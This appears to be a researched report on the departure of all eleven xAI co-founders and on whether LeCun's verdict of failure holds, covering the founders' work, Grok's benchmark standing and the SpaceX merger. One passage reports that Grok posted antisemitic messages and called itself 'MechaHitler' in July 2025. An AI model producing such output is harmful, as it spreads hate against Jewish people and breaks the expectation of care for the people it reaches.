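# The departure of xAI's co-founders and Yann LeCun's judgment that the company is a failure

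## xAI and its eleven co-founders

On June 18, 2026, the AI researcher Yann LeCun told the business channel CNBC that xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023, was "kind of a failure". His main reason was that the founding team had left. All eleven people who founded xAI with Musk had left by the end of March. It is harder to say whether losing its founders means a laboratory has failed, since it may still have its computers, models, money and the staff those founders hired.

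LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook. According to The Next Web's *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (2026), he has since founded AMI Labs, a startup pursuing world models rather than the language models that xAI sells. World models are AI systems that learn how an environment behaves, including objects, causes and the effects of actions. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

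### What Musk set out to build

xAI was a late entrant that Musk incorporated in March 2023 and announced on July 12. In *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, Pastis (2023) recalled that Musk had invested early in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought, and had sat on OpenAI's original board until 2018. Two months before the launch, Musk called himself "a huge idiot" for leaving OpenAI before it took off.

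The launch page, xAI (2023), gave the new company's goal as "to understand the true nature of the universe". Two days later, Musk and the founders tried to make this more concrete in a public audio talk, which survives in a rough machine transcript on Readwise. Musk said xAI would build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. He would not call a system AGI until it had solved at least one fundamental question. He also thought that an AI that is as curious and truth-seeking as possible would be safe, because it would find a solar system with people in it more interesting than one without them and so want to keep humanity around. Curiosity is weak protection, however, since people experiment on many things they find interesting. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, advised the team.

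xAI also had a commercial purpose. *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’* (McBride and Metz, 2023) opens with Musk's remark in the same talk that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. Kyle Kosic, one of the founders, argued that this competition was in the public interest because training the largest models takes so much capital that a couple of companies could end up with a monopoly. Kosic saw such a monopoly as the biggest danger of AI and competition as the chief remedy.

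LeCun said xAI would not be able to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Keeping up with OpenAI is a fair test of xAI because Musk chose it himself in the company's first week. It is also much easier to check than whether the company is on course to understand the universe.

xAI's entry in the contest is Grok, a chatbot that it first released in November 2023. The name also covers the family of language models behind the chatbot, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and write their answers piece by piece. Musk had one advantage in distribution that most startups lack: he could put Grok in front of the users of X, the social network he had bought as Twitter, and later into Tesla cars.

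### Three names and a new owner

At launch xAI was separate from X Corp, the company that owns X, though it promised to work closely with X and Tesla. In March 2025 Musk combined xAI and X Corp under one holding company, in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing people familiar with the deal, put xAI's share of the $1.25 trillion at $250 billion. SpaceX now reports xAI's results within its AI segment, so the segment's profit or loss is not exactly xAI's.

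In May 2026 Musk said xAI would stop being a standalone company and would be "the AI products from SpaceX", as The Free Press Journal recounts in *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo*. The company announced its new name, SpaceXAI, on its X account in early July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. On September 29 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence", or SI, instead of AI, and on October 4 Musk agreed to a user's suggestion on X that SpaceXAI become SpaceXSI. Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, noted that Musk gave no date for the change, but by late October the company's website and legal terms used the new name. This report calls the company xAI because all eleven co-founders left before it was renamed.

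### Who the eleven were

Reports put the number of founders at eleven or twelve, depending on whether they count Musk. McBride (2023) counted 12 men on the launch website, Musk included, while Gizmodo described the same group as Musk and 11 other team members. The choice slightly changes the share of founders who have left. Fortune (2026) wrote in February that six exits had cut the founding team in half, which is correct if Musk is counted, but six is a majority of the eleven people he recruited. LeCun's remark can only be about those eleven, since Musk has not left.

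The eleven co-founders' earlier careers are easier to trace than their jobs inside xAI. Beltran (2023), in *xAI org chart*, gave previous employers for all but Jimmy Ba, and all eleven spoke about their past work in the launch talk. At xAI, several had the title "member of technical staff", which AI laboratories give to almost everyone who builds models, and the press often had no clear description of a co-founder's job until that person resigned.

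| Co-founder | Previous employer | Known for | Role at xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI | AlphaStar; GPT-3.5 | Chief engineer |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Adam optimizer; layer normalization | Research and safety |
| Zihang Dai | Google | Transformer-XL, a language model design that handles longer texts | Technical staff |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Large-scale computing for GPT-4 | Infrastructure |
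| Manuel Kroiss | DeepMind | Engineering of large learning systems, including AlphaStar | Head of pretraining |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla, briefly Twitter | Computing clusters and data centers | Musk's "right-hand operator" |
| Toby Pohlen | DeepMind | Systems that learn by imitation and by reward | Engineer, at first on products and features |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | Batch normalization; adversarial examples; AI for mathematics | Researcher |
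| Tony (Yuhuai) Wu | Google | Minerva; autoformalization | Head of the reasoning team |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research | Tensor Programs; μTransfer | Mathematician |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind | Training methods for large neural networks | Head of Imagine, the image and video team |

The best-known item in the table is Adam, which Ba published with Diederik Kingma in 2014. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) credited the paper with more than 95,000 citations. Adam addresses a central problem in training any neural network, which is how far to adjust each of its many parameters at each step. A computer measures the network's error and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the error's change for each parameter. It then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Small steps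 can waste weeks of computing, large ones overshoot, and the right size for one parameter may be badly wrong for another.

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients $g$ and one of their squares:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero, so Adam first scales them up to correct for that (the hats below), and then updates the parameter $\theta$:

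$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the basic step size, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a parameter's gradient is the same at every step, the fraction is close to 1 or −1, and the parameter moves by about $\alpha$ whether the gradient is large or small. If the gradient keeps flipping sign, the average in the numerator is close to zero and the parameter hardly moves. Adam therefore fits each parameter's step to its own past gradients, with little tuning by hand. Adam and its close variants became the default way to train language models. Ba also co-wrote the 2016 paper on layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. The original transformer, from which today's language models descend, uses layer normalization throughout.

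Yang's research concerned the settings that engineers still have to choose before training with Adam, such as $\alpha$. The best values usually shift as a network grows, and training a giant model dozens of times to find them is prohibitively expensive. Yang had studied mathematically what happens to neural networks as they become very wide, in a body of theory called Tensor Programs. This led to a way to rescale a network's starting values and step sizes so that the best settings stay roughly the same as the width increases. A laboratory can then tune a small, cheap network and use the same settings for the large one. This method, called μTransfer, would clearly appeal to a new company about to spend heavily on its first big models.

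Szegedy and Wu had worked together on getting AI to do mathematics. Szegedy told the launch audience that he had spent seven years trying to create an AI as good at mathematics as any human, because he thought mathematical reasoning would show real understanding and carry over to programming and physics. Wu had helped build Minerva, a Google language model that he said beat the average high school student on mathematics exams. The two had also worked on autoformalization, which translates ordinary written mathematics into a formal language so that a computer can check every step. A language model on its own can write a fluent proof with a gap that a formal checker would catch. Wu said xAI would combine these approaches.

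The rest of the team leaned more toward engineering. Babuschkin and Kroiss had both worked on AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned the strategy game StarCraft II by playing against itself, and Babuschkin had then worked on GPT-3.5 at OpenAI. Kroiss later ran pretraining at xAI. Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Later stages build on the pretrained model, teaching it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Pretraining takes enormous computing power, and xAI gets much of its computing power from Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, its data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. The Next Web counted more than 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips there in March 2026. Nordeen's background was in the chip clusters, high-speed networks, power and cooling that such data centers need.

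The team had expertise in most of what is needed to build a large language model, from training theory to infrastructure. The launch page somewhat overstated their record by listing GPT-4 among the systems the team had "worked on and led". Kosic, who named it as a past project in the talk, was one of hundreds of contributors. The team's published methods are also a poor measure of what xAI later lost, because anyone can use them, and xAI could still use Adam after Ba left. Departing researchers take with them unpublished knowledge, such as which training runs went wrong and why, and their judgment about what to try next. Outsiders can see very little of this, which is one reason the effect of the departures is hard to measure directly.

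### Measuring the frontier

Outsiders can see the models, though. People in the industry use "the frontier" to mean the most capable models at a given date and the companies that make them. The term is relative, so a model can be at the frontier on its release and well behind within a year because competitors have released better ones. A company that improves steadily may still lose ground.

A common measure for comparing AI laboratories is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The firm runs each model through the same benchmarks, which cover areas such as scientific questions, programming and longer tasks with software tools, and combines the results into a single weighted score. This makes laboratories easy to rank but does not show where a model is strong. A company may trail in the index and still lead in some kind of work that its customers pay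 for.

Artificial Analysis also sometimes replaces tests, usually when the best models have come close to full marks, and then issues a new version of the index. A model that scores 80, 60 and 40 on three equally weighted tests averages 60. If a harder test replaces the first and the model scores 20 on it, the average drops to 40, though the model hasn't changed. A Grok model's score can therefore be compared with a rival's only when both come from the same version of the index.

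## The first four departures, mid-2024 to January 2026

Kyle Kosic, Christian Szegedy, Igor Babuschkin and Greg Yang left xAI between April 2024 and January 2026. The other seven co-founders left in the ten weeks after that. None of the first four publicly criticized Musk when they left. While the four were leaving, xAI grew from a latecomer with about 100 employees into a company that, for a few weeks, had the highest-scoring AI model in the world. So xAI's standing did not generally decline during the early exits, though it did slip in the last months of 2025.

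### Kosic and the building of Colossus

Kosic, who had overseen infrastructure, left in April 2024 and was back at OpenAI, his former employer, the next month. *One of the original employees at Elon Musk’s xAI has left* (Mathews, 2024) broke the news on June 28, taking the April date from Kosic's LinkedIn profile. Later summaries, including *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), often put his exit in mid-2024, probably because that is when it became public. Neither Kosic nor xAI answered Mathews's questions, and OpenAI confirmed only that he had returned, so there is no stated reason for his departure.

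xAI was raising money that spring, and its slides for prospective investors featured Kosic prominently as a founding member. They listed his work as automation, scalability and distributed computing, which means spreading one job across many machines. About a month after he left, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion at a valuation of $24 billion.

Kosic's return to OpenAI is the only hint of friction. Musk had sued OpenAI earlier in the year, alleging that it had breached its founding agreement, and Kosic had joined xAI arguing that the industry needed more competition. His return during the lawsuit can't have pleased Musk. But Kosic had worked at OpenAI for two years, and people return to old employers without having quarreled with the new one.

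Of the early departures, Kosic's seemed the most likely to hurt xAI quickly, because the company was about to build Colossus. Training a large model splits the calculation among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results before the next step can begin, so one broken chip or slow connection can hold up all the others. Kosic worked on problems like this, making very large clusters behave like a single computer. By xAI's own account, it still had the first 100,000 chips running in Memphis 122 days after it started work, and doubled the number in another 92.

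xAI lost Kosic, the co-founder who oversaw infrastructure, and still built one of the largest AI computers in the world within the year. He may have helped plan some of it before he left, and the company still had Ross Nordeen, the co-founder who knew data centers best. Even so, this suggests that xAI could replace some of its founders, at least in engineering work where a company can hire experienced people and buy much of what it needs.

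### Szegedy and Grok 3

xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus and released it on February 17, 2025. An early version went to the top of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Voters reward an agreeable style as well as a correct answer, so this is softer evidence than a test score, but no earlier Grok had led the ranking.

Szegedy left that month. His exit drew little attention, and he explained his reasons in later interviews. The Flip Side's *Chris Szegedy on Co-Founding xAI with Elon Musk* (2025) links his decision to an idea he calls "verified superintelligence". According to The Information Bottleneck's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (2026), he left to work on formal mathematics. These are the same reason, and it fits what he said at xAI's launch, when he had already spent seven years trying to build an AI mathematician.

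The idea builds on Szegedy's earlier work on autoformalization. He wants AI systems to put their reasoning into a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check it. If a proof passes, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it, or even read the proof. The check also helps in training, because a model can attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the proofs that pass, with no human grader. In TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), he presented this as a route both to safer AI and to models that surpass human scientists in specialized fields. The hard part is translating a problem into formal language correctly, because a valid proof of a mistranslated statement doesn't solve the original problem.

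By September 2025 Szegedy was chief scientist at the startup Morph Labs, and he then spun out his own company, Math Inc., from it. Math Inc.'s system, Gauss, formalized the strong prime number theorem, a precise description of how prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger. According to *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math*, Gauss took two weeks to finish a proof that human experts had expected would take them another year.

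Tony Wu said at the launch that xAI would combine formal methods with language models, but most of the company's effort went into Grok, which reasons in ordinary language. Szegedy may have been frustrated by that, in which case his exit reflects some disagreement over research priorities. A personal quarrel seems unlikely, since he was still giving interviews ten months later about what he had learned from working closely with Musk.

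### Grok 4 and Babuschkin's exit

xAI launched Grok 4 on the night of July 9, 2025, and called it "the world's most powerful AI model". Fortune (2025) described a change of emphasis from one model to the next: xAI had concentrated on pretraining for Grok 3 and on reasoning for Grok 4. To train a model to reason, a laboratory gives it problems with answers that a computer can check, lets it write out long attempts, and adjusts it so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. At the launch Jimmy Ba pointed out that a year earlier xAI had not even had Grok 2.

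Independent testing supported the boast. Before the launch, Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4 a score of 73 on the version of its Intelligence Index then in use. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 70 each, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus had 64. Grok 4 ranked first at its release, almost exactly two years after Musk announced the company, and two of the eleven co-founders had left by then. The lead was small, and many programmers already preferred Claude, but xAI had clearly reached the frontier.

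Grok 4 held first place on the index only until August 7, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored slightly higher.

Six days later Babuschkin, the most senior of the four, announced that he was leaving. Zeff (2025), in *Co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI departs the company*, credited him with leading engineering teams and helping to make xAI one of Silicon Valley's leading model developers. Babuschkin said he would start an investment firm, Babuschkin Ventures, to support AI safety research and back startups. He wanted to work on AI that is "safe and beneficial to humanity", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company* (2025). In his post, he warmly recalled first meeting Musk, when they talked for hours about AI and agreed that the world needed a new kind of AI company. Musk publicly thanked him, writing, "We wouldn’t be here without you."

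Babuschkin's exit may also reflect a disagreement about safety. On July 8, the day before the Grok 4 launch, Grok posted a stream of antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had to change the chatbot to stop it. Babuschkin left five weeks later to work on AI safety, and he may well have concluded that xAI was the wrong place to do it. But he did not say so, and he could have wanted to fund safety research regardless of the incident. Neither his post nor Musk's reply is evidence of a disagreement.

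Babuschkin was still at xAI while Grok 4 was being made, so its high score isn't evidence of how well the company could manage without him. Only later models could reflect his absence. In November xAI released Grok 4.1, which took first place in the Chatbot Arena ranking and lost it to Google's Gemini 3 Pro a day later. Gemini 3 Pro also led the Intelligence Index at the end of that month, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 second and Grok 4 well behind both. Musk had promised Grok 5 by the end of 2025 but put it off until early 2026.

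xAI lost ground after Babuschkin, its chief engineer, left, but the timing is only weak evidence that the founders mattered. GPT-5 had overtaken Grok 4 before he announced his exit, and OpenAI had begun work on it long before that. Musk's schedules also slip at companies that have lost no founders. A better test would be how xAI's next large model compared with its rivals, and by the time Grok 5 was due, far more of the founding team had gone.

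### The executives who left in 2025

xAI was losing managers and lawyers faster than it was losing founders.

| Person | Job | Left | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda Yaccarino | Chief executive of X | July 2025 | No successor by February 2026 |
| Mike Liberatore | Chief financial officer | Late July 2025 | OpenAI |
| Robert Keele | General counsel | August 2025 | Skydio, a drone maker |
| Raghu Rao | Head of commercial legal | By September 2025 | Oracle |
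| Lily Lim | Keele's successor | By December 2025 | James Burnham took over |
| Haofei Wang | Head of product engineering | By February 2026 | Not reported |

Yaccarino is the best known of them, but she ran the social network and had little to do with building models. X had come under the same holding company as xAI four months before she resigned. Semafor's *Linda Yaccarino steps down as CEO of X* (2025) noted that she left a day after Grok's antisemitic posts and gave no reason. In her farewell message, she said that "the best is yet to come" for X with xAI (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). The timing suggests a connection with the posts, though a chief executive's exit usually takes longer than a day to arrange.

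Liberatore joined in April, helped raise $10 billion and expand the data centers, and left by the end of July. Estrada (2025), in *The exit of Elon Musk’s xAI CFO is the latest example*, could find no reason for his departure. Liberatore later strongly hinted at one when he described his time at xAI as 102 days of "120+ hour weeks" (quoted in *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder*). In September he joined OpenAI to oversee billions of dollars of spending on AI infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hires xAI’s Former CFO After Abrupt Exit From Musk’s Firm* (2025). OpenAI had now hired both a founder and a finance chief from xAI, which Musk set up to compete with it.

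Keele came closest to open disagreement. He had been xAI's top lawyer since May 2024 and said he was leaving because he did not see enough of his two toddlers. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Names Former Rocket Scientist New Legal Affairs Head* (2025), he praised Musk's vision and intelligence but said there was "daylight between our worldviews". He also posted a video of a lawyer screaming while shoveling molten coal. According to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, he said he made it by asking Grok what running xAI's legal department was like.

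His successor, Lim, a former NASA engineer, left after only a few months. She praised Musk and her colleagues but said she had worked more than 100 hours a week. By December the job was held by Burnham, formerly general counsel of Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, who was the third person in it since the summer. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s Boring Company, xAI Get In-House Legal Overhaul* (2025) counted at least six other lawyers who had left within a few months, while xAI was preparing to fold its legal team into X's larger one. The merger with X may therefore explain some of the turnover among lawyers.

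Two communications executives, Dave Heinzinger and John Stoll, also left. In September xAI reportedly laid off about 500 of its 900 "AI tutors", the workers who write and grade examples for training Grok. Layoffs are the company's decision, so they don't show whether people wanted to stay.

Two business professors tried to explain the pattern to Estrada. Michael Morris of Columbia said that turnover among the executives who report directly to Musk at Tesla is 44%, compared with about 9% at Meta, Amazon and Netflix, and that analysts blame his demanding style and his habit of managing up to 18 people directly. Robert Kelley of Carnegie Mellon called a steady loss of top executives "a vote of no confidence" in a company's chief executive, board or strategy. That doesn't fully explain the departure of Keele, who admired Musk and missed his children, but the way Musk ran the company also led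 to the hours that drove some people away.

Morris's figures allow a rough check on whether the founders were leaving unusually fast. If these are yearly rates, about eight of eleven people would have left over the two and a half years from July 2023 to January 2026 at Tesla's rate, and about two at the other companies' rate. Four founders left. That is still a lot, since founders usually own more of the company than hired executives and have more reason to stay, but it was not unusual for people working under Musk.

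### Yang's illness

Yang announced on January 20, 2026 that he was stepping down because he had Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. He planned to focus on recovering and stay on as an informal adviser. He thought he had probably caught the disease long before, but that the symptoms became noticeable only after he "pushed [himself] hard building xAI and weakened [his] immune system" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis*, 2026). His post gives no sign of a quarrel with Musk, and his offer to keep advising the company suggests there wasn't one.

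It does repeat Liberatore and Lim's complaint that working at xAI was exhausting. Exhaustion is much better documented in these exits than any dispute with Musk. Polite farewells are weak evidence that there was no dispute, because people who leave a startup often still own shares in it and may want to work with its investors again. But Keele's remark about worldviews shows that a departing employee could publicly admit to a difference with Musk, and none of the four founders did.

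The departures do not seem to have troubled investors. In January 2026, xAI raised money at a valuation of about $230 billion, nearly ten times its valuation the month after Kosic left, although $2 billion of the new money came from Tesla, which Musk runs. When Yang stepped down, xAI still had most of its research leaders. Manuel Kroiss ran pretraining, Wu ran the reasoning team, and Ba was in charge of research and safety.

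## The SpaceX merger and the last seven departures, February to March 2026

The seven co-founders still at xAI after Greg Yang stepped down had all left by March 27, 2026. Tony Wu went first, on February 9, a week after SpaceX bought the company, so the departures took less than seven weeks. Ordinary turnover under Musk can't explain this, because at the 44% rate Michael Morris gave for Tesla executives, a group of seven would typically lose fewer than one person in that time. The seven said little about their reasons, and most of the explanations come from Musk, former colleagues and unnamed insiders. These accounts suggest that Musk was unhappy with xAI's products and pushed out at least some of the people in charge of them.

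### A sale between two of Musk's companies

SpaceX announced the purchase on February 2 in a statement signed by Musk. According to GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal*, investors received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. Some xAI executives could take $75.46 in cash per share instead, which implies a price of about $527 for a SpaceX share. People familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that it valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. At those values, xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of a combined company worth $1.25 trillion.

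Some outlets got the $250 billion price of xAI wrong. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) gives the value of the combined company in its headline as if it were the price of xAI, five times the actual figure. *SpaceX acquires xAI for $125bn* (Capacity, 2026) gives half the correct figure. The $250 billion covered both the AI laboratory and X, which xAI's holding company also owned and which the 2025 merger had valued at $33 billion.

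The price is also weak evidence of what xAI was worth, because Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, whereas in an ordinary takeover the buyer tries to pay as little as possible. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes the two companies as "under common control". SpaceX therefore rewrote its past accounts to include xAI's earlier results. Still, the $250 billion price was only slightly more than the roughly $230 billion at which xAI had raised money in January.

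Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's stated purpose was to put data centers in space, which he believes will get around the high cost of electricity and other resources for AI on Earth. Skeptics pointed to a more immediate benefit, which was that SpaceX could help pay the enormous sums xAI needed for chips, power and buildings. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. SpaceX, by contrast, had earned about $8 billion in 2025 before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, according to Reuters figures in Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026).

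Both purposes may be real. Either way, the merger gave xAI a rich owner and made it much less likely to run out of money, so the co-founders who left over the next two months were probably not escaping an imminent bankruptcy. They left shortly before SpaceX planned to list its shares on the stock market.

### Wu and Ba leave within a day of each other

Nolan dated Wu's announcement to Monday, February 9, and The Next Web dated it to February 10, probably because Wu posted around midnight in some American time zones. Jimmy Ba then announced his own departure on Tuesday, February 10.

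Both were friendly about leaving. In the posts quoted in Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Loses Half of his xAI Founding Team*, Wu thanked Musk for believing in the mission and said he would miss the company's people and its "warrooms". He wrote that it was time for his "next chapter", in an era when "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains". He sounded as if he was planning a startup, though he didn't say so.

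Ba also thanked Musk and promised to stay close "as a friend of the team". The rest of his post was about the future of AI. He expected "recursive self improvement loops", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, to go live within twelve months, and he thought 2026 would probably be the most consequential year yet for the human species. He wrote that it was time to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", a play on the gradients used in Adam, the training method he co-authored. Since he expected all this within a year and still left a large AI laboratory, he presumably thought he could do more elsewhere. But he did not criticize xAI, and his optimism, even if sincere, may have had little to do with why he left.

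Firstpost's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses final co-founders amid exits* (2026) later said that Wu and Ba had cited internal developments at the company. The posts that Outlook Business quoted don't support this, and Outlook Business wrote that neither had given a reason.

Besides the two co-founders, Nolan counted at least six other researchers who left within the same few weeks, including Hang Gao, a member of the technical staff. Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* reported that at least seven other technical staff had announced exits since the start of the year, though xAI had not confirmed them. The technology site TechCrunch reported that at least three of the departing engineers were starting something new together.

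Vahid Kazemi, a researcher who quit xAI just before SpaceX bought it, complained to NBC of 12-hour days and a lack of originality, since the big AI laboratories were all "building the exact same thing". He also suggested that the merger had made some colleagues reconsider, because a small AI company can grow faster than "a trillion-dollar space company". His account is useful because few others who left gave both their names and their reasons. But he left before the merger, so he could only report or guess how it affected the people who stayed.

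### Four product teams

Musk presented a new structure for xAI at a meeting of the whole staff on Wednesday, February 11, and put the recording on X. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) listed its four core areas:

- Grok's chatbot and voice product
- coding
- Imagine, which makes images and video
- Macrohard, a software company that AI agents would run

"What matters is velocity and acceleration," Musk told the staff.

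All four areas are products. They did not include reasoning, which Wu had led, or research and safety, which Ba had led. xAI may have kept such teams inside or alongside the four areas, so the omission does not mean that the work stopped. But two months later, Business Insider's Kay (2026) reported in *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk* that xAI had narrowed both men's roles before they left, which fits the omission. Research leaders have an obvious reason to leave a company that is reorganizing around products, whether or not anyone tells them to.

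Two of the five remaining co-founders were responsible for three of the four areas in the new structure. Guodong Zhang led the work on both coding and Imagine, by Kay's account, and Toby Pohlen took charge of Macrohard. Both left within about a month.

### Pohlen, Dai and Zhang

Pohlen left in late February, weeks after he was appointed to lead Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do anything a white-collar worker does on a computer. The name is a play on Microsoft. Such an agent repeatedly looks at the screen and chooses what to click or type. Long tasks are hard because mistakes accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Macrohard also had to compete with tools that programmers already used widely, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

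By mid-March xAI had reportedly put Macrohard on "pause". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) blamed the loss of staff for stalling the company's biggest bet on AI in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*. Kay later reported that several of the project's leaders had left and that it had become a joint project with Tesla. Pohlen's departure is the clearest case of a co-founder's exit that seems to have set back something xAI was building, but cause and effect are hard to separate. Musk was privately frustrated with Macrohard's progress, and Pohlen had led it too briefly to be responsible for most of that.

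Zihang Dai, who worked on xAI's coding tool, Grok Code, had left by mid-March. Zhang announced on March 12 that he had left too. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang on image generation, had also left. Quiroz-Gutierrez counted about a dozen senior engineers who had left before these two co-founders.

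Nine of the eleven co-founders had now left, leaving Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen. Several reports gave a higher number. Electrek's *Musk admits xAI ‘not built right’* (2026) said 10 of 12 were gone, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* also gave 10. They probably counted Musk among the twelve founders but not among those still there.

### Musk says xAI was "not built right"

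On the day Zhang announced his exit, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from scratch. He also acknowledged that xAI's coding tools could not compete with Claude Code or Codex, according to The Next Web. Chief executives rarely speak this way about a company they have just sold. Electrek noted that Tesla had disclosed its $2 billion investment in xAI only six weeks earlier. Tesla shareholders were already suing Musk over that investment, alleging that he had steered their money into his own private venture, and his post gave them a new argument.

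It is not obvious what Musk thought had gone wrong. Eight months earlier, Grok 4 had briefly led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so xAI had recently been at the frontier. But it lacked a strong coding product, and by early 2026 coding tools had become one of the main ways for AI companies to earn money. Musk's remark that xAI was not built right makes most sense as a judgment on its products and organization, and is less convincing as a judgment on everything the co-founders had done. Musk had also run xAI from the start, so if he was right, much of the responsibility is his.

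Kay reported that, as part of the rebuilding, xAI had cut dozens of employees from the Imagine and Macrohard teams since February and brought in engineers from Tesla and SpaceX to help run the company. Firstpost described executives from those two companies assessing xAI's teams. Rocket and car engineers may be good at finding waste and enforcing deadlines, but they are less likely to know which experiments would improve a language model.

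xAI also hired two people who clearly did know about coding tools. Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg came from Cursor, a startup that makes a popular AI coding tool and that investors had valued at $29.3 billion the previous November. Musk and a colleague began going through old job applications as well, looking for good candidates xAI had turned down. "My apologies," he wrote to them.

Musk compared this to his early years at Tesla, where he forced out Martin Eberhard, a co-founder and the first chief executive. Another co-founder, Marc Tarpenning, left soon after. Two more chief executives followed before Musk took the job himself, and Tesla later became the most valuable car company in the world. But as Kay noted, Tesla had few competitors in electric cars at the time, whereas xAI was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in a crowded field. Franco Granda, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook,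 told Kay that many people would assume from Musk's record that the method would work again, but he doubted that an AI company could withstand it.

Granda's doubt is reasonable. A car company that loses its engineers still has a factory and a design, and it may have years before a rival catches up. An AI laboratory's best model can be out of date in months, and the people who know how to build the next one can easily find other jobs. The Next Web reported that Meta had offered up to $300 million over four years to keep top researchers. But xAI had shown with Colossus that it could lose a key co-founder and still carry out a very difficult engineering project quickly.

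### Kroiss and Nordeen

News reports on March 25 said Kroiss had told people he was leaving. He led pretraining and had also worked on coding. His departure was probably one of the most serious losses for xAI's future models, because a pretraining run can occupy a huge data center for months and a bad decision at the start is very expensive to correct. With Wu and Ba already gone, xAI had lost the co-founders in charge of pretraining, reasoning and research.

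Nordeen left on Friday, March 27, and the reports disagree about how. The Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years* said that he had resigned and that his xAI employee badge had disappeared from his X profile. Kay wrote that xAI had abruptly cut off his access to its systems and that he had disappeared from a group chat with Musk and hundreds of engineers. Nordeen made no announcement, but he later posted a photo of a hiking trail captioned "Touching some grass".

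The Asia Business Daily took its story from Business Insider, which also published Kay's article, so the two versions are not independent. Gizmodo also credited Business Insider with the news that all eleven were gone. The Asia Business Daily may have used "resigned" simply to mean "left". Kay's account is better evidence because it is later and much more detailed, and it makes a dismissal more likely than a planned resignation. It doesn't settle the matter, because companies often cut off people's access as soon as they resign, particularly if they can reach sensitive systems.

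If Musk did dismiss him, Nordeen was a surprising choice. He was a longtime friend of Musk's cousin James and one of the "three musketeers" who helped with the takeover of Twitter, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. A former colleague described Nordeen to Kay as "Musk's handler" and said, "I thought he'd go down with the ship." Nordeen was also the co-founder whose job had least to do with AI research, so his exit is weak evidence of what researchers thought of xAI and better evidence of how far Musk was willing to go in replacing the people around him.

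### Did they quit or did Musk push them out?

In February, Musk attributed the exits to a reorganization that he said had "required parting ways with some people". He also told staff that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones, according to a New York Times report cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. These remarks suggest that the departures were his decision, and Kay thought a later post by Musk also implied that he had fired co-founders.

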